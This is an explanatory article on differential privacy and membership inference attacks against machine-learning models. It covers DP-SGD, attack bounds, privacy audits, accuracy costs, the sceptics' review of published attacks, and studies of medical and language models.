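DARE UK stresses that differential privacy is a property of the procedure. The published number 58 is neither private nor disclosive by itself, because that depends on how likely the procedure was to produce other numbers. A procedure without randomness can't be differentially private, since an attacker who knows the other records could run it with and without the patient's record and see which result matches the published number.

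### Training in clipped and noisy steps

For neural networks, the standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes many small steps, and each step moves the parameters in the direction that would improve the predictions for a batch of patients. The direction for one patient is called that patient's gradient. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, describe what DP-SGD does in each step:

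1. It picks a batch at random, including each patient with the same probability.
2. It computes each patient's gradient and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length C.
3. It adds up the gradients, plus normally distributed noise in proportion to C.
4. In most versions, it divides the noisy sum by the batch size before moving the parameters.

Without the second step, an unusual patient, such as the 41-year-old non-smoker with heart disease, could change the model too much for the noise to hide.

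Every step uses up some of the budget. If 1,000 steps each have an epsilon of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10. A more careful calculation, which accepts a small delta, gives

ε√(2k × ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

for k steps. With a delta of one in 100,000, the total is about 1.6. Newer methods, such as Rényi differential privacy, often give lower totals still. The choice of method does not alter the model or what it leaks. It only changes how much leakage the developer can rule out.

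### The limit on membership inference

Let S be the set of all models about which a given attack answers "member". The probability of getting such a model is the true positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false positive rate if it was not. The definition therefore says

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use this inequality, which holds for any attack, however much computing power or outside data it uses. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality. With a delta of 0, it is the stricter of the two once the false positive rate exceeds 1/(1 + e^ε):

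1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ

The table shows the best that any attack could do with a delta of 0.

| Epsilon | Members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% | At 0.001% | Largest advantage | Precision if half the candidates are members | Precision if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.0011% | 0.05 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
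| 2 | 0.74% | 0.0074% | 0.76 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.99 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% | 0.999 | 99.97% | 97% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can identify at most 0.27% of members. At an epsilon of 8, the same attacker could in principle identify nearly all of them, so the guarantee gives almost no protection at that false-alarm rate. It still limits an attacker who wrongly flags only one non-member in 100,000 to identifying at most 3% of members.

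The precision columns follow from the odds rule, under which a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If the prior odds are even, precision is at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), a limit that *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) also reports.

The advantage column comes from adding the two inequalities. Rearranged, they say that

(1 − TPR) + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε × (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

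where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The sum is (1 + e^ε)(1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ), so

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) derived this limit in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. Yeom and colleagues' earlier limit, e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.69, so it rules nothing out in that range.

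### The limit on guessing a missing value

Yeom and colleagues proved that any attribute inference attack can be turned into a membership test with the same advantage. The member gap, which is how much more often an attack succeeds on training patients than on held-out patients, therefore has the same limit as a membership test's advantage. That limit is 5 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.1 and 46 at an epsilon of 1. If staff find a reliable gap of 20 points in a model that supposedly has an epsilon of 0.1, either the training code has a fault or the held-out patients differ from the training patients.

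The definition also limits what an attacker can learn about a single value in a record. Suppose two versions of the training data differ only in whether the 62-year-old smokes. If the guarantee covers replacing one record with another, the attack can be at most e^ε times as likely to answer "smoker" for one version as for the other. If both versions were equally likely beforehand, the attacker is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, or 73% at an epsilon of 1. Many guarantees cover only adding or removing a record. Changing the smoking value then counts as two steps, a removal and an addition, and the limit at the same epsilon rises to 82%.

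In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) extended this to any starting odds, and to attacks that single out a person or rebuild a whole record. If the patient's record had been left out, the attacker could succeed no more often than the best guess made without the model. Including the record can raise that success rate no higher than the true positive rate a membership attack could reach at a false positive rate equal to the success rate of that guess, so the table above applies here too. If a patient is equally likely to be registered with any of 1,000 doctors, a guess made without the model is right 0.1% of the time, and an attack on a model with an epsilon of 1 is right at most 0.27% of the time.

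Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from using general relationships in the population, which is why Jayaraman and Evans's attack to infer hospital patients' ethnicity kept its precision at an epsilon of 1.

### Why a single epsilon can mislead

A single pair of epsilon and delta poorly describes the protection that normally distributed noise gives. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the number μ instead. Under this guarantee, nobody can tell whether a record was used any better than they could tell which of two bell curves, with centres μ standard deviations apart, a single value came from. In the LiRA example, the curves for the 62-year-old smoker were two standard deviations apart, so that patient's exposure corresponds to a μ of 2.

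Suppose a procedure has a μ of 1. With a delta of one in 100,000, its epsilon works out at about 4.4.

| | What epsilon 4.4 and this delta allow | What the procedure really allows |
|---|---|---|
| Members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Largest advantage | 0.98 | 0.38 |

With a delta of one in ten billion, the same procedure has an epsilon of about 6.5. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) objects that there is no agreed standard for a negligible delta, so whoever reports the guarantee can choose one that makes epsilon look smaller. It adds that a guarantee with a positive delta does not by itself rule out catastrophic failure. For example, a procedure that publishes the whole dataset in one of every 100,000 runs on average, and otherwise publishes nothing, has an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in 100,000.

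The 2020 US census illustrates how much the choice of conversion affects the calculated risk. Its state-level data have an epsilon of 10.6 and a delta of one in ten billion. According to Kulynych and colleagues, an attacker's chance of guessing right could rise by more than 99 percentage points under a standard conversion, by up to 73 points under a calculation based on Rényi differential privacy, and by up to 52 points under their own. With the tighter bound, less noise is needed to guarantee any given level of risk.

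They also calculate that for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the rise is below 0.001 points. This is less reassuring than it looks, because they measure the rise from the best guess without the release. That guess is "healthy", which is right 99.99% of the time, so even publishing the raw records could add only 0.01 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by choosing a convenient starting point.

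### Measured leakage and the guarantee

In 2019 Jayaraman and Evans compared the differential privacy guarantee with what attacks achieved. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on 10,000 shopping records or photographs, with epsilons from 0.01 to 1,000, and attacked the models with the methods of Shokri and colleagues and Yeom and colleagues. At an epsilon of 1,000, where the guarantee rules out nothing, the better attack had an advantage of only 0.10 against the regression trained on photographs.

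The regression leaked little about membership even without noise. Of the records that the attack flagged, 56% were members when the regression was trained without noise, compared with 55% when it was trained with noise. Noise did reduce the leak from the neural network trained on the same photographs. The figures for the unprotected network imply that the attack's advantage was about 0.72. At an epsilon of 1,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, the advantage was 0.40, a reduction of nearly half.

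Jayaraman and Evans also reported that, at the same epsilon, newer methods of adding up the privacy budget left models more exposed to attack. Erlingsson and colleagues replied that this happens because those methods permit less noise. They trained a regression model on shopping records with a fixed amount of noise and calculated its epsilon in several ways. The newest method gave an epsilon of 10, and simple addition gave 8,421. An attack on this model with a false positive rate of 5% caught 7.8% of members.

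The attack's result also gives a lower limit on epsilon. Rearranging the first inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

which is ln(7.8/5) = 0.44 here, ignoring sampling error. The true epsilon lies somewhere between 0.44 and 10. Erlingsson and colleagues used a weaker formula, based on the advantage, and got 0.04.

Researchers call this calculation an audit. It can disprove a guarantee but can't confirm one, since a better attack might raise the lower limit on epsilon. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 100 of the first group (10%) and 10 of the second (1%). These rates suggest an epsilon of at least 2.3. To allow for chance, the tester uses the low end of the plausible range for the first rate (8.2%) and the high end for the second (1.8%), which gives 1.5. If the developer promised an epsilon of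 1, that promise is false. *UniAud* (2025) describes this method, along with refinements that use other ranges.

Training 2,000 models is infeasible for a large network, so Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one. The tester includes each of many test records, or "canaries", in the training data with probability one half, then guesses which ones were included. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0, no guessing method can get more than 73% right on average. A tester who gets 800 out of 1,000 right has shown that epsilon is at least about 1.25.

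Recent work has tried to raise the lower limits that one-run audits find. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used Bertran and colleagues' attack to make the guesses, and in some cases got limits three times as high. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report audits that come close to the theoretical limit for several procedures, including some with a positive delta, where earlier one-run audits had always fallen short. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, consider a tester who can see inside DP-SGD training. They add up the canaries' signals rather than turning each one into a yes or no, which would lose information.

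Audits have also exposed a mistake in the theory. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual analysis of DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of gradients, but many programs then divide that sum by the batch size, which depends on whether the patient is in the data. If the batch has 101 patients with that patient and 100 without, the noise after division is 1% smaller when the patient is included. This difference is too small to notice in one parameter, but with a million parameters, an attacker who knows the other records can measure the spread of the noise to within about 0.07% and easily detect it. Dividing by a number fixed before anyone sees the data would avoid the problem.

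Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of which rely on Opacus, Meta's free software for private training. All four leaked more per step than the usual analysis allows. The tests used small datasets and an attacker who sees the update from a single step. Someone who has only the finished model would find the extra leakage harder to exploit, but the reported epsilon is still too low.

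### The cost in accuracy

Jayaraman and Evans concluded that privacy settings with little loss of accuracy gave meaningless guarantees, and settings with strong guarantees gave useless models. Their network trained on photographs lost about 24% of its accuracy at an epsilon of 100, even with the newer accounting. Without privacy protection, that network classified only 17% of new photographs correctly. Their network trained on shopping data came close to its unprotected accuracy only at an epsilon of 1,000.

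Better accounting has recovered some of that loss. Kulynych and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to tell positive texts from negative ones, with noise chosen so that an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record could rise by at most 15 percentage points. Their calculation needed less noise than the older one for the same risk, and it raised the model's accuracy from 52%, barely better than chance, to 70%. Google has also trained a large language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy.

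In 2022 DARE UK found that adding enough noise for acceptable privacy typically reduces accuracy too much, and that staff and researchers generally have to agree on a compromise case by case, which may be unrealistic while they are still planning the research. Jebreel and colleagues doubt that such defences are worth their drawbacks, and say that even a 1% loss of accuracy can matter in diagnosing a rare disease.

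Small groups are likely to lose the most accuracy. Suppose a batch contains 900 patients who show a common pattern and 3 who show a rare one, and the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 5C. The 900 can shift a parameter by up to 900C, or 180 times the noise, while the 3 can shift it by at most 3C, which is less than the noise. Shortening the gradients makes this worse because it cuts the most from the longest ones, which tend to belong to patients whom the model predicts badly.

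Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few people, whatever the training method. At an epsilon of 0.1, removing three patients from the training data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. A training method that reliably picked up something that could be learned only from those three patients would break the guarantee. A private model therefore works worst for the unusual patients who are most exposed in an ordinary model.

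### Families, factories and whole hospitals

Protection weakens as groups grow, because epsilon for n people is n times the value for one person. At an epsilon of 0.1, the 40 factory workers with damaged hearing have a joint epsilon of 4, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about 55 depending on whether their records are included. DARE UK thinks this calculation is of little use for planning unless staff know the size of every sensitive group in advance.

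Epsilon is also multiplied when one person has several records. If the guarantee covers a single hospital visit, the epsilon for a patient with five visits is five times the stated value. Kulynych and colleagues note that developers of language models trained on internet text can often protect only single documents, while facts about one person may be spread over many.

Humphries and colleagues tested membership inference attacks when members resemble each other more than they resemble non-members. They divided census records into two dissimilar clusters, trained neural networks with differential privacy on one, and used the other as non-members. The attacks did far better than on a random split of the records, and sometimes identified members perfectly. They also improved when the members came from one hospital or health region and the non-members from others. Humphries and colleagues emphasise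 that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which limits only the effect of any one record. The attacks instead use what all the records together reveal about the kind of person in the data.

A real attacker may face this situation, with a model trained at one clinic and a list of names from the whole city, even though a tester would call the comparison group badly chosen.

### Why it does not fit the rules for tables

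A release can satisfy a minimum-count rule and still fail differential privacy. Under a minimum of five people per cell, the hospital may publish the exact figure of 57 smokers. The probability of publishing 57 is one with the patient's record included and zero without it. Differential privacy requires the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, which is impossible for any finite ε. DARE UK therefore says that the rule of five gives no finite ε. An exact average over a million people has no finite ε either.

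A differentially private procedure could publish a noisy count of a cell that contains one person, which a checker would refuse to release. It could also show that nearly every smoker over 80 has heart disease, since that finding doesn't depend on any single patient.

Staff cannot verify an epsilon by inspecting the model file, because an ordinary training procedure and a private one could produce exactly the same model. They need the training code, the amount of noise, the number of steps and a record of every other model trained on the same patients, since each of those models also uses up some of the privacy budget.

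## Do the attacks succeed against models as they are really released?

Adding noise reduces accuracy, so a data holder needs to know whether attacks on ordinary models work well enough to justify it. Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that developers who use it to measure privacy will overestimate the risk and give up accuracy unnecessarily. They support this with a logical argument about what a successful attack could reveal and a count of how often published attacks have worked against models that someone might use.

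### Alice, Neil and his income

Domingo-Ferrer, who also worked on the review, uses an example of two neighbours to explain the logic. Alice knows Neil's age, sex, job and postcode, and wants to learn his income from a model trained on personal records. As in Yeom and colleagues' attack, she can run a membership test on his record once for each possible income, filling in that income each time. Suppose she infers from the tests that the training data contain a record with Neil's characteristics and an income of $48,000.

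Alice still cannot be certain that Neil earns $48,000. Unless the data cover everyone, the record may belong to someone else who matches him. Even with complete data, she can be certain of his income only if all the records that match him show about the same amount, a condition Jebreel and colleagues call uniqueness of the confidential value. If one record shows $48,000 and another $110,000, she cannot tell which is his.

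But if the data were complete, Neil's membership would never have been secret. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox, and it holds however good the attack is. They also require the attacker's starting knowledge to be plausible, and consider an attack contrived if Alice must already know a lot about Neil.

They advise developers to check the training data against these conditions before adding any noise. If the data meet them, training on a random sample or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones should reduce accuracy less than differential privacy would.

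Domingo-Ferrer has similar doubts about two other attacks. Property inference uncovers facts about the training data as a whole, for example that an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men. This may embarrass the developer but reveals little about any one person, unless all the data came from one person, such as the owner of a phone that trains its own copy of a model. Reconstruction means rebuilding the training records. An attacker could run a membership attack on every possible record, but once a record contains 64 bits of information or more, this is as infeasible as guessing an encryption key. Another method reconstructs records from the updates computed during training, but someone who has only the finished model never sees those updates.

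Each of the hospital's heart-disease records contains far fewer than 64 bits. With 80 possible ages, 100 weights, 100 blood pressures, and yes/no entries for smoking and disease, there are 3.2 million possible records, or about 22 bits, so a computer can try them all. The obstacle is false alarms. If the model was trained on 1,000 patients and the attack wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand, the attacker ends up with about 3,200 false records and at most 1,000 real ones.

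### Thirteen attacks and 61 tests

Jebreel and colleagues then examine 13 influential attacks, published between 2017 and 2024, that need only query access to a neural network classifier. The inventors tested each attack on two to seven datasets, giving 61 attack-dataset pairs. The table shows the review's conditions for a genuine threat and how many pairs (or, for the condition on computation, how many attacks) meet them.

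| Condition | Threshold | Total | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model not overfitted | Accuracy on training data at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 37 pairs with enough data | 10 |
| Target model competitive | Accuracy on new data within 5% of the best published | 50 pairs with enough data | 12 |
| Flags reliable | Precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member | 61 pairs | 16 |
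| Attack affordable | At most one extra model and no very complex calculation | 13 attacks | 5 |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. Two came close, both on images of handwritten digits, but one needed 50 extra models and the other was unreliable. Seven pairs used a competitive model that was not overfitted, all on handwritten digits, an old extract of US census records or a small set of cancer data.

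The share of members among the candidates matters most for the reliability condition. Shokri and colleagues' original attack had a precision of 97% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, when half the candidates were members. It caught 99% of members and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-members. Out of 1,000 candidates of whom 100 are members, it would flag 99 members and about 28 non-members, so its precision would fall to 78%. To reach 95% precision with that mix, an attack has to flag members at 171 times the rate it flags non-members, but this one flags them at only 32 times the rate.

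LiRA succeeded on CIFAR-10, where it flagged members 2,200 times as often as non-members at its strictest setting. But it identified only 2.2% of members at that setting, and the model it attacked classified 90% of new photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best published model.

The counts show only what researchers had demonstrated by 2024, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Jebreel and colleagues draw. Where a pair fails because the target model was overfitted or inaccurate, the experiment doesn't show how the attack would have done on a better model.

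At least nine of the 61 pairs have no usable precision figure, so the 16 reliable ones come from 52 or fewer. But several of the 16 are based on very few people. One attack reached 100% precision on records of hepatitis patients by flagging a single patient correctly. Another perfect score came from about three photographs per run. An attack with a true precision of 80% would get three flags in a row right about half the time.

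The competitiveness condition is hard to apply outside standard benchmarks. A hospital that releases the best model it could train on its own patients' data may have no published result to compare it with. Even on CIFAR-10 the condition is hard to meet. It requires 94.5% accuracy, and the model that Jebreel and Sánchez trained with careful precautions against overfitting, as an example of realistic practice, reached 94.1%.

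### What careful training does to the strongest attack

Jebreel and Sánchez ran the kind of experiment the review found missing. They used LiRA with 256 shadow models and compared ordinary training with two improvements. The first is a set of precautions against overfitting, such as randomly flipping, cropping and recolouring the photographs, or switching off random parts of the network during training. The second is to start from a network already trained on a large public collection of photographs and adjust it briefly to the new task. The table shows the percentage of members LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would identify 0.1%. Accuracy on new records is in parentheses.

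| Data | Ordinary training | With precautions | With precautions and a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10.3 (93.6%) | 2.7 (94.1%) | 0.5 (97.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 15.8 (69.3%) | 3.1 (68.2%) | 2.4 (83.6%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.27 (98.7%) | not tested | 0.11 (98.9%) |
| Shopping records | 4.5 (94.9%) | 0.8 (93.2%) | not tested |

This is the best evidence for the sceptics. Careful training cut LiRA's success several times over, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and on traffic signs the attack did little better than guessing. A real attacker would do worse, because these figures use the best possible cutoff for each target model. Jebreel and Sánchez instead chose the cutoff from shadow models, aiming to wrongly flag one non-member in 100,000, but the attack on the carefully trained CIFAR-10 model wrongly flagged 33 in 100,000 on average. When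 that model also used a pretrained network, the attack's precision was 71% if one candidate in ten was a member.

The same experiment shows a weakness in the review's test for overfitting, which allows a gap of up to 10 points between accuracy on training data and on new data. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model passed, with 99.9% accuracy on its training photographs and 93.6% on new ones, yet LiRA identified a tenth of the members. A developer who checked only accuracy would think this model safe, but its average loss was 71 times as high on new photographs as on training photographs. On CIFAR-100, even after all the precautions, LiRA identified 24 times as many members as guessing would.

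### Does the attacker need certainty?

The membership paradox assumes that an attacker can confidently match a record to a person only if the data are complete. This is true when the attacker knows little. Suppose a region had 100,000 hospital patients last year, each admitted once, and a model was trained on the records of 10,000 of them. Alice, the attacker, knows the age, sex and postcode area of Neil, one of the patients. With 80 possible ages, two sexes and 50 postcode areas, there are 8,000 combinations, so if patients are spread evenly, about 12 others share Neil's. If exactly one training record matches, there is an 8% chance that it is his.

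If Alice also knows Neil's admission date, there are 2.9 million possible combinations of details, and the expected number of other matches drops to 0.03. If exactly one record matches, the probability that it is Neil's is about 97%, even though nine tenths of the patients were never in the data. The protection comes from other patients who share the details Alice knows, and a few more details can rule them out.

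An attacker who knows so much is sometimes implausible, as Jebreel and colleagues could reply, but a relative who drove Neil to the hospital knows the date, and so do an employer who recorded his sick leave and an insurer who paid the bill. The answer depends on how much the attacker knows, which differs from one attacker to the next.

The demand for 95% precision is also open to question. Jebreel and colleagues themselves write that an effective attack should "significantly shift the attacker's prior belief", and an attack that raises the chance of membership from 10% to 78% does that. Some attackers, like the recruitment agency, can act on a 78% chance. Suppose an insurer expects to save $20,000 by refusing somebody who has had cancer and to lose $1,000 in profit by refusing somebody who has not. Refusing is profitable whenever the chance of cancer is above about 5%, so the insurer would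 need far less than 78% precision from a membership attack on a cancer study. Being able to deny taking part in the study would not help a customer who had been refused.

Jebreel and colleagues accept that the argument about unknown values doesn't apply to studies of a sensitive condition, because everyone in the data shares the same confidential value. The data don't have to cover every patient either, as long as Alice can tell that the record is Neil's. The review includes one such dataset, the hepatitis records, but the model there was clearly overfitted, with an accuracy of 99.8% on training records and 87.1% on new ones. This example shows how the harm would occur, but not that a good model would cause it.

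Attacks also improve after a model is released, but copies people have already downloaded stay the same. Within two years of LiRA, RMIA cut the number of extra models an attacker needs from dozens or hundreds to a handful. Researchers also adapt attacks to new kinds of model. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced the first attack designed for models that generate medical images. Earlier attacks worked poorly on these models because some scans are easier to reproduce than others, whether or not the model trained on them. The new attack corrects for this and outperformed the earlier attacks on several datasets.

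The attacks may also come to require less expertise. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tests whether AI agents can audit the privacy of clinical models. It includes a shadow-model attack because an agent can run one by typing commands, without access to the model's internals.

### Large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually from an enormous collection of web pages. Attacks that need little computation had done only slightly better than guessing against such models, and strong attacks had been tried only on small ones. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the weak results were due to the attacks or to the models themselves.

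They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web texts, using up to 50 million texts per model. They ran LiRA on each target with 128 shadow models. To match common practice, they trained most models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, using each text once.

| Parameters | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
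| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing for every model, so earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak. But its AUC never reached 0.7 under normal training, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. More computing power would not have helped much, since increasing the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

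Attacks worked better when Hayes and colleagues departed from normal practice by training models on the same texts more than once. The attack's AUC was 0.744 against a model trained twice on half the texts, compared with 0.620 against one trained once on all of them. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. Half of all the texts were members, so a member was about 2.5 times as likely as a non-member to be in this group. By the odds rule, if one candidate in ten were a member, only about 22% of the texts above the same cutoff would be members.

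Texts that could be identified as members were not necessarily easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 texts and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed text, the chance was about one in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing those 50 tokens. An attacker who didn't already have the text would also not know which attempt had succeeded.

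These results contradict several earlier reports of attacks on large language models with an AUC of about 0.8. In those experiments, the non-members were texts written after the model's training cutoff. Hayes and colleagues note that newer texts differ from older ones, so an attack could score well by recognising recent writing. The same problem arises when staff compare a hospital's training patients with patients from a later year.

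For web text that a model is trained on only once, the evidence favours the sceptics, at least on average. However, the largest model in the experiment is far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and nobody outside a large company could train 128 copies of a chatbot to repeat the test. The evidence is less reassuring about fine-tuning, where, for example, a hospital takes a public language model and continues its training on patients' letters. Domingo-Ferrer cites a study that found models far more vulnerable after fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune on a small collection and go through it several times, and Hayes and colleagues' experiments with repeated training on the same text suggest that this is one reason.

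### Chest X-rays, patient by patient

Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, attacked diagnostic models and measured success separately for each patient. According to Nature Asia's summary, they used seven large datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and health records. The attacks could succeed almost perfectly on some patients even when average success was close to guessing. The number of highly exposed patients rose with the size of the model, and patients from underrepresented groups, such as those with less common diagnoses, were more exposed.

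MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, quotes Knolle as saying that earlier assessments measured only average risk. It also reports that the attacks failed for a large proportion of patients. Both points fit the earlier example of ten exposed people among 2,000. The sceptics' counts are mostly based on results averaged over a whole dataset, so they cannot rule out that a model that looks safe exposes a few patients.

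An experiment by Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, shows how much the developer's choices matter in models built on foundation models, which are large networks that one group trains on a very large dataset and others adapt to their own tasks. A developer can leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small final part, called the head, on data from local patients. The head can be linear, like the hospital's heart-disease formula, or a small neural network.

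Askari and Golnari took 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays, and set aside 10,500 for the attack. For each combination of foundation model and head, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of those 10,500 patients, and ran a version of LiRA on them. In the last column, a patient counts as highly exposed if, for their most exposed image, a model trained on the patient would at least 90% of the time score higher than a model that was not.

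| Foundation model | Head | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Highly exposed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | network | 0.715 | 0.827 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO | linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
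| RAD-DINO | network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

Within each pair of rows, the two heads are about equally good at diagnosis, but the neural network exposes many more patients. On a second set of X-rays, from the US National Institutes of Health, using the neural network with RAD-DINO raised the share of highly exposed patients from 1.5% to 16.8%, again with almost no change in diagnostic performance. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safer one. Askari and Golnari found that shorter training also reduced the leak, with little or no loss of performance.

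A highly exposed patient is not necessarily identified. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, an attack on a patient who just reaches the 90% mark would catch that patient only about 10% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the worst model as a whole, a flag at that rate would be right 93% of the time if one candidate in ten were a member, and 56% of the time if one in a hundred were. The higher figure is just short of the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require. The RAD-DINO results on CheXpert also need some caution, because that foundation model was pretrained on CheXpert images.

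Still, these experiments weaken the argument that the attacks take too much computation. The foundation model stays the same, so an attacker has to run it only once on each image and then train hundreds of small heads, which Askari and Golnari trained in parallel. An attacker who knows which public foundation model a hospital used, and has similar X-rays, could do the same.

Foundation models encode a patient's sex, age and race, so Askari and Golnari also tested whether the patients whose characteristics are easiest to read from the X-ray are the easiest to single out. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the link between the two was too small to matter, and erasing sex, race and age from the foundation model's output left the leak unchanged. The patients at risk were those whose images were unlike other people's. This is compatible with the higher exposure of underrepresented groups in the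 other audit, since people from a small group have fewer others who resemble them.

### Models that write medical histories

Some foundation models learn from health records instead of images. They treat a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and predict the next codes. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, EHRMamba2, which they trained on the public hospital records in MIMIC-IV.

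In one test, the model received the beginning of a patient's history, with any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and generated many continuations. The patient was flagged if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Share of patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from the first 50 codes | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
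| Infectious disease | 5% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age learns nothing from this model. An attacker who knows 50 of the patient's codes can sometimes infer a hidden diagnosis with fair confidence, but a good doctor might infer it from the same codes. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with very few CD8 immune cells, which Tonekaboni and colleagues consider sound medical reasoning. The test does not compare its flags with those for patients outside the training data, so it does not show how much comes from memorised records.

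The researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same. For a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after several falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which they found suspicious because nothing in the record pointed to drinking. In two cases, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made much the same prediction for people of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern rather than memorised the patient. The test is rough, since a model could memorise a patient by details other than age.

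Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a membership attack on 10,000 histories from inside and outside the training data, and found no significant difference in scores. The attack scores each history by how low a probability the model assigns to its least likely codes. This is weak evidence of safety because the attack uses no shadow models, and Hayes and colleagues found that such attacks can fail on language models that LiRA attacks successfully. Finally, Tonekaboni and colleagues gave the model an age and a diagnosis that occurs only once in the training data. Two of these diagnoses, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led the model to predict a sensitive condition. But both diagnoses are themselves cases of substance abuse or mental illness, so the attacker would already have known the sensitive information.

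### Harm without an attacker

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes how memorisation can hurt patients even if nobody attacks the model, a possibility that the sceptical argument leaves out. Hospitals often use a model on the same population that supplied its training data, so many patients will be assessed by a model trained on their old records. If the model has memorised that someone was healthy, it may be slower to detect that the person has fallen ill.

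Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of four large datasets of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and emergency-department records. Each model was trained on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, and the researchers then compared the models' predictions from each patient's later records. Models trained on a patient's earlier records sometimes gave clearly different predictions from the other models, and in a few cases the probability of a diagnosis differed by more than 70 percentage points. In one dataset of electrocardiograms, the effect was still detectable more than 25 years later. When patients came back with a new illness, models trained on their old records were less likely to detect it.

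The type of model made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of emergency-department records for which including the patient in training significantly changed the predictions.

| Model | The patient's training records | The patient's later records |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% |
| Neural network (ResNet) | 3.61% | 0.12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% |

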